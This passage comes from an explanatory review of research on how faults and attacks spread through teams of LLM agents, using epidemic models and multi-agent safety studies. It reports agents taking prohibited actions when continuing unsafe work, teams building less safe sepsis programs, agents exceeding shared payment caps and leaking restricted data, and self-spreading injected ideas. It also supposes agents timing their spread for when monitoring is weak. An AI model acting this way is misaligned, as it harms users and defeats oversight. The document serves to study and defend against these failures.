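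A meaningless codeword also gives agents nothing to correct. The fitted recovery rates were between 0 and 0.025, so low that the condition predicted growth in every network with two-way links. The experiment therefore never tested the condition near its threshold. In the one-way chain, where ρ is zero, 92% of agents repeated the codeword by the end.

The model fit logs from the researchers' attack experiments less closely, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points. They also fitted the model to teams protected by a system that checks claims in messages and blocks false ones. The growth condition still held in all four protected settings, even though only 4% to 18% of agents were affected by the end. Two of these settings had the same margin above the threshold, but one ended with 17% of agents affected and the other with 8%. Xie and colleagues call their criterion a heuristic, not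 a calibrated predictor of risk.

### Handoffs times adoption

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, use an epidemic model to explain how one agent's rare deviation could become a collective failure. They separate the chance that an agent invents an unsafe strategy from the chance that it adopts one from another agent. If all agents are alike, the reproduction number at the start, R₀, is

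R₀ = expected handoffs × chance of adoption.

The expected handoffs are the number of times an affected agent's work reaches another agent before someone corrects or isolates it. If an affected refund agent passes its notes to four others, and each has a 20% chance of adopting the false rule, R₀ is 0.8. The first agent affects 0.8 others on average, those affect 0.64 more, and so on. The expected size of the cascade, including the first agent, is

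1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − R₀) = 5.

An R₀ of 0.5 would give an expected outbreak size of 2 agents, and an R₀ of 0.9 would give 10, so small errors in estimating R₀ change the expected size greatly as R₀ approaches 1. At or above 1, this calculation gives no finite size. Above 1, a fault might affect a substantial share of a very large population, although it could still die out early.

The number of agents affected also varies widely around the average. If the four handoffs are independent, 41% of faults stop at the first agent (0.8⁴). The rest affect nearly eight agents on average.

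Total harm depends on both how often faults start and how far they spread. If one fault starts each week, an average of five agents are affected per week. Halving the number of faults that start would reduce this to 2.5. Halving the chance of adoption would reduce it to 1.7, because R₀ would fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

### Mixed model families

If the agents use different models, a single adoption rate is not enough. Wu and colleagues instead use a table that shows, for each pair of agent types, how many agents of the second type one affected agent of the first type is expected to affect. R₀ is the largest eigenvalue of that table.

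Suppose half the retailer's agents use model X and half use model Y. Each affected agent passes the fault to an average of 0.5 agents of its own type and 0.6 of the other type. The fault would die out within either type alone, but R₀ for the whole population is 1.1, so the fault can spread. If the retailer checked messages between the two types and halved the spread between them, R₀ would fall to 0.8.

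*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with made-up values for two unequal groups. A compromised networked agent spreads the fault to an average of 0.35 networked agents and 0.08 isolated ones, while a compromised isolated agent spreads it to 0.10 networked agents and 0.12 isolated ones. These values give an R₀ of 0.381. Applying the cascade formula of Wu and colleagues to the same values gives an expected cascade size of 1.70 agents if the fault starts with a networked agent and 1.33 if it starts with an isolated one.

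### What Wu and colleagues measured

One experiment tested whether agents would continue unsafe work already in progress. Four models each attempted 20 simulated tasks, in areas such as finance and software release. They took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks. When their history contained unsafe steps by another model and they received an instruction to continue, they took a prohibited action in 40% to 95% of tasks, which was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers simply asked for the harmful action.

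If these percentages were true adoption rates, and every agent that acted also passed the strategy on, R₀ would exceed 1 if each agent made more than 2.5 handoffs at the lowest percentage, or just over one at the highest. But the researchers presented the unsafe work as the agent's own history, which may influence it more than a message from an unfamiliar agent. They did not measure onward transmission or recovery, so they have no estimate of R₀.

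Estimating handoffs also requires a complete list of the ways agents can communicate. Wu and colleagues found that two test environments meant to be separate could exchange data under the default network settings of one widely available agent tool. A contact matrix based only on the intended links would have missed this connection.

### Measured reproduction numbers

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured spread directly in a simulation of assistants with private memories whose users exchanged ordinary files. Its reproduction numbers come from a supplementary experiment of 12 larger runs, each with 30 assistants and three contaminated files at the start. The researchers traced each new case to the last contaminated source the assistant had read, or to the last file it had read from an affected assistant.

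| Model | Reproduction number, steps 0–15 | Reproduction number, steps 16–30 | Share of assistants reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 90–100% |

The early numbers are all above 1, and they fall later as fewer unaffected assistants remain. The model with the highest early number did not have the widest spread. A single Kimi assistant affected 19 others, and without it Kimi's early number would be about 1.4. The estimates come from three runs and 19 to 30 early cases per model. They describe a deliberate attack that the researchers tuned to each model, so they do not apply to ordinary errors.

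Spread was very uneven. Across the 12 runs, 53% of affected assistants did not affect any others, while the most active 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. Epidemiologists call this superspreading and measure it with a dispersion parameter, which is lower when transmission is more uneven. The parameter was 0.37 for Kimi and 0.62 for DeepSeek, compared with rough estimates of 0.1 to 0.6 for SARS and COVID-19. GPT-5.6 Luna showed no superspreading, and none of its assistants affected more than three others.

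Uneven spread changes the risk even if the reproduction number stays the same. Suppose the number is 1.5 and every agent affects one or two others. A fault then always spreads beyond the first agent. If instead one agent in ten affects 15 others and the rest affect none, 90% of faults stop at the first agent, but the remaining 10% grow quickly. A tester who ran this second system five times would have a 59% chance of seeing no spread at all.

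Files can also keep spreading a fault after an agent has recovered. In one run, a single file directly affected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. A model that treats a fault as gone once the agent drops it would underestimate this kind of spread.

Across 36 smaller simulations, network measures such as group size and number of contacts barely correlated with the share of assistants affected (correlations were between −0.05 and 0.07). This does not disprove the spectral threshold, because the original source could reach every assistant in all of these simulations. The result suggests that the number of links is a poor substitute for records of which contaminated files agents read.

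### Evidence that spread is easy to stop

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that ideas which encourage agents to pass them on can spread, but that a simple defence works well. In the main test of large-scale spread, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings. If an affected agent has a probability p of passing on the idea at each meeting, it must meet more than 1/p agents for the number of affected agents to tend to grow. The measured probability was 55% when the idea was in an agent's standing instructions, so two meetings would be enough. It was 17% when the agent had stored the idea in another file, so six meetings would be needed.

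Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions made the agents almost completely immune to such ideas. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop ideas that could overcome it. Many warned agents also persuaded the affected agent to drop the idea, so in the epidemic model's terms, the warning both lowered transmission and raised recovery.

Susceptibility varied sharply between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fully resistant in these tests, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a simulated social network, the researchers' usual method failed to produce an idea that spread successfully. They also found no idea that had spread very successfully in the records of Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

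The file-sharing study also offers some support for this view. Its assistants saved new memories without a security check. When the researchers tested an automated classifier on 104 contaminated memory lists, it flagged them all. An improved version still caught contaminated lists reliably and wrongly flagged only 4 of 24 lists containing legitimate instructions. The classifier usually missed false beliefs that came without an instruction to pass them on.

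In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), however, agents became more antisocial after playing competitive games with others, and repeating their original instructions often made this worse. A warning that names the threat may therefore work where a general reminder does not, although the two studies tested different kinds of spread.

### Agents that are not identical or randomly mixed

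The simplest epidemic models assume that individuals are alike and meet at random. *AgentWorm* (2026), for example, projects an attack's spread through 40,000 agents by assuming that each contacts five others per cycle. Multiplying five by measured success rates of 40% to 84% gives reproduction numbers of 2.0 to 4.2. These figures depend as much on the assumed number of contacts as on the measured success rates.

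Contact in real systems is much less even. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the most popular 10% of agents on Moltbook receive nearly half of all incoming interactions. The average number of contacts per agent can therefore understate the risk from hubs. In the six-agent star, that average is only 1.67, but ρ is 2.24. With a β of 0.15 and a δ of 0.3, a calculation based on the average would predict that a fault dies out, while the spectral threshold predicts that it grows.

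Agents may also respond to the group as a whole instead of to each contact separately. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) added agents with a fixed opinion to a population of 50 others. Once the fixed-opinion agents exceeded a critical share, the population adopted their view and could keep it even after the researchers removed them. In such a group, one affected agent might have almost no influence while ten change the majority's view. A reproduction number measured from a single starting agent could therefore be well below 1 even when a larger number of affected agents would spread the fault through the population.

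Agents can also plan. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) compares the spread of strategies between agents to the exchange of genes between bacteria, but notes that bacteria cannot reason about the future. An agent that wanted to spread a strategy might seek out the best-connected agents or wait until monitoring was weak. β and δ would then change in response to the defences, so values measured before the retailer added a check might not hold afterwards.

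## How much harm does working as a team add?

A team of agents can cause harm because one member is faulty, or because dividing the work creates problems that a single agent would not have. Measuring each cause requires a different comparison. Suppose the retailer runs the same 1,000 claims through its three-agent refund team and through a single agent that does the whole job, then repeats both runs with a fault planted in the step that reads receipts.

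| Wrong payments | No planted fault | Planted fault | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-agent team | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Single agent | 8 | 23 | 15 |

The top row shows that the team makes 18 more wrong payments with the fault than without it. The first column shows that, in normal use, the team makes four more wrong payments than a single agent. The retailer needs all four figures to learn whether teamwork makes the fault more damaging. Here the fault adds three more wrong payments for the team than for the single agent.

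### One tampered agent among seven

*HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) compared the same simulated finance team under different conditions. The team had seven specialist agents, which handled policy, customer service, risk, compliance, fraud, financial analysis and portfolios. A router chose which specialists to consult, and a final gate approved or rejected the request. All of them ran on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model.

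Each query ran twice from the same starting database, once clean and once with an attack. REPA also uses paired runs, but to predict how a change will spread, while HARP records how far it did. For each agent, the researchers scored how much the attacked output differed from the clean one in its numbers, wording, named accounts and decision. They averaged this score with the scores of two AI judges, then calculated

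harm amplification = total deviation of all participating agents / total deviation of the targeted agents.

If an attacker tampers with the intake agent and the deviations are 0.4 at intake, 0.3 at the checker and 0.5 at payment, the amplification is 1.2/0.4, or 3.

The tests covered 12 scenarios, three for each of four types of fault. The table gives the averages with no defence in place. Impact measures how badly a run went on a scale from 0 to 1, based for instance on whether the team used the right account. Clean runs averaged about 0.05.

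| Fault | Amplification | Attack success rate | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tampered agent | 3.91 | 58% | 0.18 |
| Several colluding agents | 1.47 | 69% | 0.30 |
| Corrupted shared information | 1.64 | 71% | 0.33 |
| Delayed or recurring attack | 1.49 | 60% | 0.49 |

The fault with by far the highest amplification had the lowest success rate and impact. An operator who ranked faults by amplification alone would put the least damaging one first.

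The results also depended on the tampered agent's role. Attacks that made the risk agent understate a risk succeeded 88% of the time, with an amplification of 4.62, compared with 44% and 3.44 for attacks that made the financial analyst inflate a share price. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to later agents treating a risk rating as evidence for their own decisions.

### Why the amplification ratio can mislead

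The ratio cannot fall below 1 because the total for all agents includes the targeted ones, so it cannot show that a team dampened a fault. It may even rise when a team catches a fault. For example, if the checker approves a claim in the clean run and correctly rejects the tampered version, its changed decision counts as deviation.

The ratio also shrinks as the attacker targets more agents. If five agents each deviate by 0.2, their total deviation is 1.0. The ratio is then 5 with one targeted agent and 1.67 with three, even though the team behaved identically. In HARP, the first type of fault targeted one agent and the other types targeted two or three, so part of the gap between 3.91 and the other ratios comes from how the ratio is calculated.

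Subtracting the two totals instead of dividing them shows a smaller difference between the faults. Deviation outside the targeted agents averaged 0.65 when the attacker tampered with one agent and between 0.34 and 0.44 for the other faults. Tampering with one agent still produced the most deviation, but less than twice as much as the other faults, and it left more untargeted agents that could deviate.

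Some of that deviation may not be caused by the attack. Language models seldom word an answer the same way twice, and the formula does not subtract the normal differences between two clean runs. If the targeted agent deviates by 0.16, and four others each differ by 0.1 between any two runs, the ratio is 3.5 even if no error spread.

A defence can change the ratio without changing the total, as the share-price scenario shows for two defences. LlamaFirewall screens for injected instructions and hijacked goals. IntegrityGuard, the researchers' own defence, compares each agent's output with its task and tool results, and replaces suspicious outputs with a blocking message.

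| Defence | Deviation of targeted agent | Deviation of all agents | Amplification | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.55 | 3.44 | 44% |
| LlamaFirewall | 0.13 | 0.58 | 4.38 | 30% |
| IntegrityGuard | 0.36 | 0.55 | 1.52 | 6% |

IntegrityGuard more than halved the ratio while the total stayed at 0.55, because the targeted agent's deviation rose. The blocking messages may explain that rise, since they differ from the clean outputs they replace. The success rate, not the ratio, shows that IntegrityGuard stopped most attacks. LlamaFirewall also stopped some attacks, but its ratio rose. IntegrityGuard also reduced the share of harmless queries handled correctly from 100% to 78%.

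A tester who uses the ratio should therefore publish both totals and the attack success rate with it. Even then, HARP cannot show whether teamwork added harm, because it did not test a single agent with the same faults.

### Error amplification by team structure

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams of agents with a single agent in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. Every system had the same total token budget for reasoning.

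They report two kinds of error amplification. The trace-level factor uses the tokens in each trace to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The last column below shows this ratio, calculated from the average success rates.

| Structure | Trace-level factor | Average success rate | Failure rate relative to single agent |
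|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined together | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator plus direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Orchestrator only | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

Independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, even though their trace-level factor was 17.2. The other structures failed about as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor slightly higher, at about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level factor did not significantly predict performance once they accounted for other measures, such as efficiency.

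The highest trace-level factor also belongs to the only structure in which agents never exchange messages, so it cannot measure errors passing between agents. The researchers attribute it to the lack of any check before the system combines the agents' outputs. The order of the structures can therefore help a designer decide whether to add a checking step. But all these figures measure unfinished or wrong work, much of which would harm nobody.

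### Nine agents and a sepsis test

Measuring harm requires a task in which a bad result would hurt someone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent or a team of nine did the whole job. In the team, a project manager split the work into eight parts, one for each coder. The coders shared files but could not message one another. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model.

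No program could meet both goals in the instructions, which were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. The cost limit allowed the program to treat only 14 patients, so it could catch at most half the cases. Catching the 27 cases needed to reach 95% would have cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

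The safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program caught. In a second task, the same team built a news recommender, with one goal for total views and another for limiting misinformation. Its safety score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, in percentage points.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
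| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |

A gap of 59 points means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. The most capable model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. An operator could not have predicted either gap from the model's behaviour alone, or one gap from the other.

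The two columns are not on the same scale. The news test set contained only 45 legitimate articles, so a full list of 50 could score at most 90%, and most systems scored fairly high. That left less room for a gap than on the sepsis task.

An average can hide a few very bad runs, so the researchers also compared the 10th percentile, the score that a tenth of runs fall below. With roughly 30 runs per combination, each 10th percentile depends on about three bad runs. On both tasks, the remedies that raised the average mostly raised this score too, except for Mythos Preview on the news task.

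### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues point to diffusion of responsibility to explain why nine copies of a model would build a more dangerous program than one copy. The term comes from psychology and describes people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. A payment agent might notice a $900 refund on a $90 kettle and send it anyway, because its task is to pay approved claims. Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, but in this case it means nobody stops the refund.

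To look for this behaviour, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, whether any noticed that patients were being harmed, and whether any then tried to fix the problem. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams than with single agents, even though any of a team's nine agents could have run the test.

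Testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the safety gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams, but only 3.9 points higher among runs with the same record of these three behaviours. On the news task, the behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which fell from 12.4 points to 10.4, and that reduction could be due to chance.

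The sepsis result is good evidence for the explanation but does not prove it. The researchers chose which runs used a team, but they did not control how the agents behaved. A confusing division of the work, for instance, might both discourage testing and lead to a worse program. The model reading the transcripts also had each run's final score, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support every positive finding with a quotation.

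The news task gives reason to doubt that diffusion of responsibility is the general cause. Agents in teams discovered harm in only about 7% of news runs, compared with 27% of sepsis runs, so they rarely had to decide who should fix it. Most of the gap on the news task remains unexplained.

### Which remedies worked

The researchers tried several changes to the team. The table shows how many points four of these changes added to its safety score, averaged over the five models. The last row shows the gain from replacing the team with a single agent.

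| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead, one of the eight coders, was responsible for the safety of the finished program and had permission to change any file. The project manager wrote the specification before dividing the work. With both a safety lead and a specification, every model's sepsis score returned to the single agent's range. On the news task, every model's score came within a few points of the single agent's except that of Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points below.

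The safety lead and the specification seem to work differently. On the sepsis task, the three behaviours explained 76% of the safety lead's effect but only 6% of the specification's. The specification did not lead agents to test more, and the researchers suggest it made each coder more cautious.

Peer review was unreliable whether coders reviewed one another or dedicated reviewers or the manager did it. Neither asking reviewers to consider the safety of the whole program nor telling every coder that safety was its personal responsibility made review reliable. For the refund team, this suggests that a retailer should make one agent responsible for the final payment and let it reopen any earlier step, which may help more than adding another agent to check summaries.

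A remedy could seem to work only because its instructions mention safety, so the researchers also ran a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. The target range for the team covered the results of single agents with and without those sentences.

### Proposals that a single agent would refuse

The sepsis and news tasks came from an earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In that study, agents also wrote business proposals for ten clients whose situations were based on cases that US regulators had brought against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that had led a real lender into discriminatory lending.

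With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without refusals. Human raters who judged 74 proposals without knowing which system wrote each one also found the teams' work less ethical. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72, a somewhat smaller gap than the AI judge found.

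Refusals had little effect inside a team. When some agents declined to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them. Agents with broad roles tended to raise ethical concerns, while agents with narrow roles, such as financial projections, did not. The refund team has the same weakness if the payment agent never sees the checker's doubts.

The gap depended heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared on the proposals and the sepsis task but did not change on the news task. In the later study, the sepsis gap was large again with newer models, at 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 59 with Mythos Preview, although the teams were also designed differently.

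Shen and colleagues found little or no gap between single agents and teams with two OpenAI models. With GPT-4.1, single agents and teams both had low ethics scores, so the lack of a gap doesn't show that teams are safe. With GPT-5-mini, the teams often failed to work at all because agents sent emails in the wrong format.

Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the proposal test with five Claude models. They found a clear gap between the team and the single agent for Opus 4.1, some gap for Opus 4.7 and smaller gaps for the other three. Adding an ethics lead with authority over the team raised the Opus 4.1 team's score above the single agent's. Their comparison leaves out runs that produced no proposal, which in one condition removed 124 of a single agent's 150 runs. If many of those were refusals, the comparison omits the single agent's most cautious behaviour and probably understates the gap.

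### A separate agent for each user

In those studies, all the agents worked for one client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examined agents that serve different people but share a resource. It compared a team with one agent per user to a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The tests covered 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

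In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, and the team achieved 30%. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, but nobody annotated these transcripts for it.

In a second setting, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic. A booking succeeded if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost a slot got a new one. With Opus 5, the coordinator succeeded in 84% of cases and the team in about 70%. When patients' details arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all the relevant facts in 80% of the Opus 5 team's failures, so missing information was often not the reason.

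Timing caused trouble in a third setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. In each scenario, one user had a particular request, sometimes for safety reasons, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the team. In at least 94% of completed team runs, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order. But the request reached that agent's working context before the order went through in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model.

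A simple software rule helped with this by blocking each order until the agent had read its waiting messages. When the researchers reran failed episodes with this rule, the team met the request in 73% of reruns with Opus 5. Since 45% of failed episodes succeeded when rerun without any change, the rule itself added about 28 percentage points.

The study also included silent teams, whose agents could not message one another. This makes it possible to separate the effect of splitting up the work from the effect of conversation.

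| Opus 5 result | Coordinator | Silent team | Team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best value | 64% | 7% | 30% |
| Clinic, successful bookings | 84% | 81% | 70% |

In the computing budget setting, splitting the work caused almost all the harm, and messages undid some of it. At the clinic, splitting the work did little harm because even agents that sent no messages shared the calendar and patient notes, but messages made the results worse. Comparing just a single agent with the full team would have shown only that the team did worse in both settings.

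### Facts that only one agent knows

Splitting information among agents can also mislead them, even when they talk freely. Anthropic tested this with a hidden-profile task, a design from research on human groups. Four agents discuss two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. The facts they all share favour the wrong option. Each agent also has facts that the others lack, and pooling these would show which option is right.

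Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups using the other models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than tossing a coin, because the facts that all the agents shared favored the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The refund team could face the same problem if only the intake agent knew that a customer had returned an empty box, while every document the agents shared supported the customer's claim.

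This test measures the harm from dividing information as well as the harm from discussion. The single agent had an advantage that no member of the group had, so the result applies to teams whose members hold different facts. It provides little evidence about teams whose agents all read the same file.

### When teams do as well or better

Teams do best on work that divides naturally into separate parts. On financial analysis, Kim and colleagues found that an orchestrator with specialists succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, a relative improvement of 80.8%. Different agents could study a company's filings, news and operations at the same time. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every team did worse than the single agent, and a team of agents working independently did 70% worse.

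Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately on assigned sections of code found 21. The coordinating team used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half the flaws it found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods found about as many flaws per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so a company could gain by using both.

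Better instructions can also reverse a team's disadvantage. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from relatives and to finish the booking before ending the call. The teams' success rate with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. But they gave these instructions only to the teams, so a coordinator with equally good instructions might have done just as well. The extra single-agent runs in *Aligning AI Teams* guard against this problem.

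### Is a single agent the right baseline?

A single agent is a natural baseline because developers mostly train and test models that way. If a team of the same model behaves worse, the usual safety tests have missed something. Srinivasan and colleagues also treat the single agent as the target, arguing that it shows how a fully informed and aligned decision-maker would handle the trade-off. This adds a value judgement to the measurement, because in the sepsis task a higher safety score always meant higher costs, and the instructions did not say which goal should come first. Most people would probably side with the single agent there, since a missed case was fatal, but the right choice is less obvious for a retailer weighing fast refunds against fewer errors.

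The comparison is fair only if nothing but the number of agents changes. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful requests given either directly to a model or to a planner that passed instructions on to that model. Adding the planner changed several things at once, because the planner could refuse or rewrite the request, and the model was also told that the planner had approved the task.

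| Model carrying out the task | Complied when asked directly | Complied through a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 35.6% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9% | 37.8% |

Adding a planner made two models safer and two less safe. The safest model when asked directly was the second least safe in a team. The planner was a different model from the one carrying out the task, so these differences combine the effects of teamwork and of mixing models. A tester can separate these effects by changing one thing at a time, for example by giving the second model the planner's instructions without telling it that anyone has approved them.

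Some harms can only happen when there are several agents. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, built 210 tasks that can run with one agent or several, and recorded when agents used forbidden tools, opened forbidden files or passed on information they should have kept private. An intake agent can wrongly send a customer's card number to the checker, but a single agent has no other agent to send it to. Including such leaks in the team's total makes the team look worse on a test that the single agent could not fail, but leaving them out ignores a risk of using a team. The clearest solution is to report them separately.

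Violations in that study also accumulated as runs grew longer, and team runs tend to be longer. If a team commits six violations in a 60-step task and a single agent commits two in 20 steps on the same task, their rates per step are equal, but the team commits three times as many per task. The rate per task matters to the retailer. An engineer can also use the rate per step to help see whether the team commits more violations because it takes more steps or because it behaves more riskily at each step.

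Sometimes a single agent is not a realistic alternative. Patients of one clinic may all accept a shared booking agent, but rival companies are unlikely to let one agent negotiate for all of them. When separate agents are necessary, the coordinator's score shows what better coordination could achieve, and the practical choice is between ways of organising those agents.

A comparison between a team and a single agent should cover attacks as well as ordinary mistakes, even where one agent could do the whole job. A single refund agent would need permission both to change a customer's bank details and to send money, so an attacker who hijacked it could divert a payment without hijacking another agent. Splitting those permissions between two agents might cause a few more mistaken refunds but make a large theft harder. A test that counted only wrong payments in normal use would make the single agent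 look better.

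## How can harm be measured when no single agent breaks a rule?

A team can cause harm even if every agent stays within its own limits. Suppose each agent in the refund team may give a customer a goodwill credit of up to $20, and the retailer allows each customer no more than $40 in credits per quarter. A customer who complains three times in a quarter could get $20 from a different agent each time, for a total of $60.

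| Agent | Credit | Within the agent's $20 limit? | Customer's total | Within the $40 cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | $15 | Yes | $15 | Yes |
| Checker | $15 | Yes | $30 | Yes |
| Payment | $15 | Yes | $45 | No |

Checking agents separately can miss harm that is divided among them. Here, separate checks would show three permitted credits. The extra $5 appears only in the joint record, the combined trace of what all the agents did for this customer.

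The joint record must also cover enough time. If each complaint is a separate episode, each trace contains only one permitted credit. The retailer should therefore count customers instead of credits. If 1,000 customers receive three credits each and 50 of them exceed the cap, the violation rate is zero per credit but 5% per customer.

If n agents can each pay up to L once, the total can reach nL, so their individual limits guarantee a shared cap of C only if nL ≤ C. Three agents with $20 limits could pay $60. To guarantee the $40 cap this way, the retailer would have to lower each limit to $13.33, which would rule out a $20 credit even for a customer who had received nothing else. A check on the running total would allow that credit and still protect the cap.

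### Properties a workflow must preserve

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tests for this kind of failure in simulated companies. Each test pairs an operation, such as giving credits, with a property that must still hold afterwards, such as the cap. A run scores 1 if the property holds and 0 if it does not, and is left unscored if the evidence is inconclusive. *EAIR* attributes a violation to an interaction only if the evidence also identifies where the agents interacted, how that contributed to the violation, and which steps in the trace show it.

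They list 13 risks in five families and tested one from each.

| Operation | Property to preserve, for example | Risk tested | Risks not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that has an individual limit | A shared spending cap | Agents pursue their own targets and together exceed the cap | Two agents favour each other's requests; a few agents capture a shared resource |
| Reviewing and signing off | Judgement based on evidence | Reviewers defer to a powerful colleague | The majority suppresses an expert's objection |
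| Handing over and combining information | Whether a decision is final | The meaning changes on the way | Evidence goes missing; one source counts as several |
| Delegating to a specialist | The requester's permissions | The specialist reveals restricted data | Nobody owns a required check; an agent oversteps or neglects its role |
| Choosing who does a task | Tested ability | The task goes to the wrong reviewer | Agents exaggerate their ability to win work |

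### Testing the shared cap

In the cap test, one simulated customer contacted five service agents over twelve simulated days. Each agent could pay the customer once, up to $20 without approval, and the cap was $40 per quarter. Ten models ran the workflow six times each.

The total exceeded $40 in 48 of the 60 runs. In 47 of those (78% of all runs), at least two agents had paid and no payment was above $20. This rate was 70% under mild pressure to meet performance targets and 87% under strong pressure. It varied by model from two of six runs to all six.

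The simulation made this failure likely. The customer sought money from each agent without mentioning earlier payments. Looking up those payments took six simulated minutes, and agents had only six to ten minutes to meet most of their targets. Larger payments raised customer satisfaction scores. The cap appeared only in a handbook that agents had to search for, and no software enforced it. The 78% figure therefore shows that ten different models can fail in this way, but it is not an estimate of how often deployed teams do.

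In 69% of the 48 runs, the agent whose payment crossed the cap could already see the customer's earlier total, so missing information was only part of the problem. Only one of the 48 agents explicitly acknowledged the cap. In one run, payments of $15, $20 and $5 added up to $40. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10, then the service recovery agent read the new total and paid $15, bringing it to $65.

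Those last two agents stayed within their personal limits but arguably broke the handbook's rule. EAIR still counts the run as an interaction failure, because the excess depended on payments by several agents. A metric based on the joint record can measure the harm without anyone having to decide which agent is to blame.

### Failures that later steps can stop

The other four tests found failures at very different rates.

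| Test | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to power | A reviewer publicly repeated a colleague's false claim that an outside supplier had caused a fault | 20.0% of 120 runs if the colleague was a powerful vice-president, 1.7% of 120 if an intern |
| Changed meaning | An email misinformed a customer about whether a discount had approval or was awaiting it | 25% of 150 runs |
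| Delegated access | Restricted data reached an employee who had no right to it | 78% of 90 runs |
| Wrong reviewer | A contract bypassed the only reviewer with access to company policy | 62% of 240 runs |

These rates describe different stages of harm. Restricted data that reaches the wrong recipient is already a privacy breach, while a contract sent to the wrong reviewer may do no damage if someone catches the problem later. The failure passed through every later stage to approval in only 6 of the 240 contract runs. In the discount test, information changed on the way in 96 runs, but later steps caught the error in 60 of them before it reached the customer.

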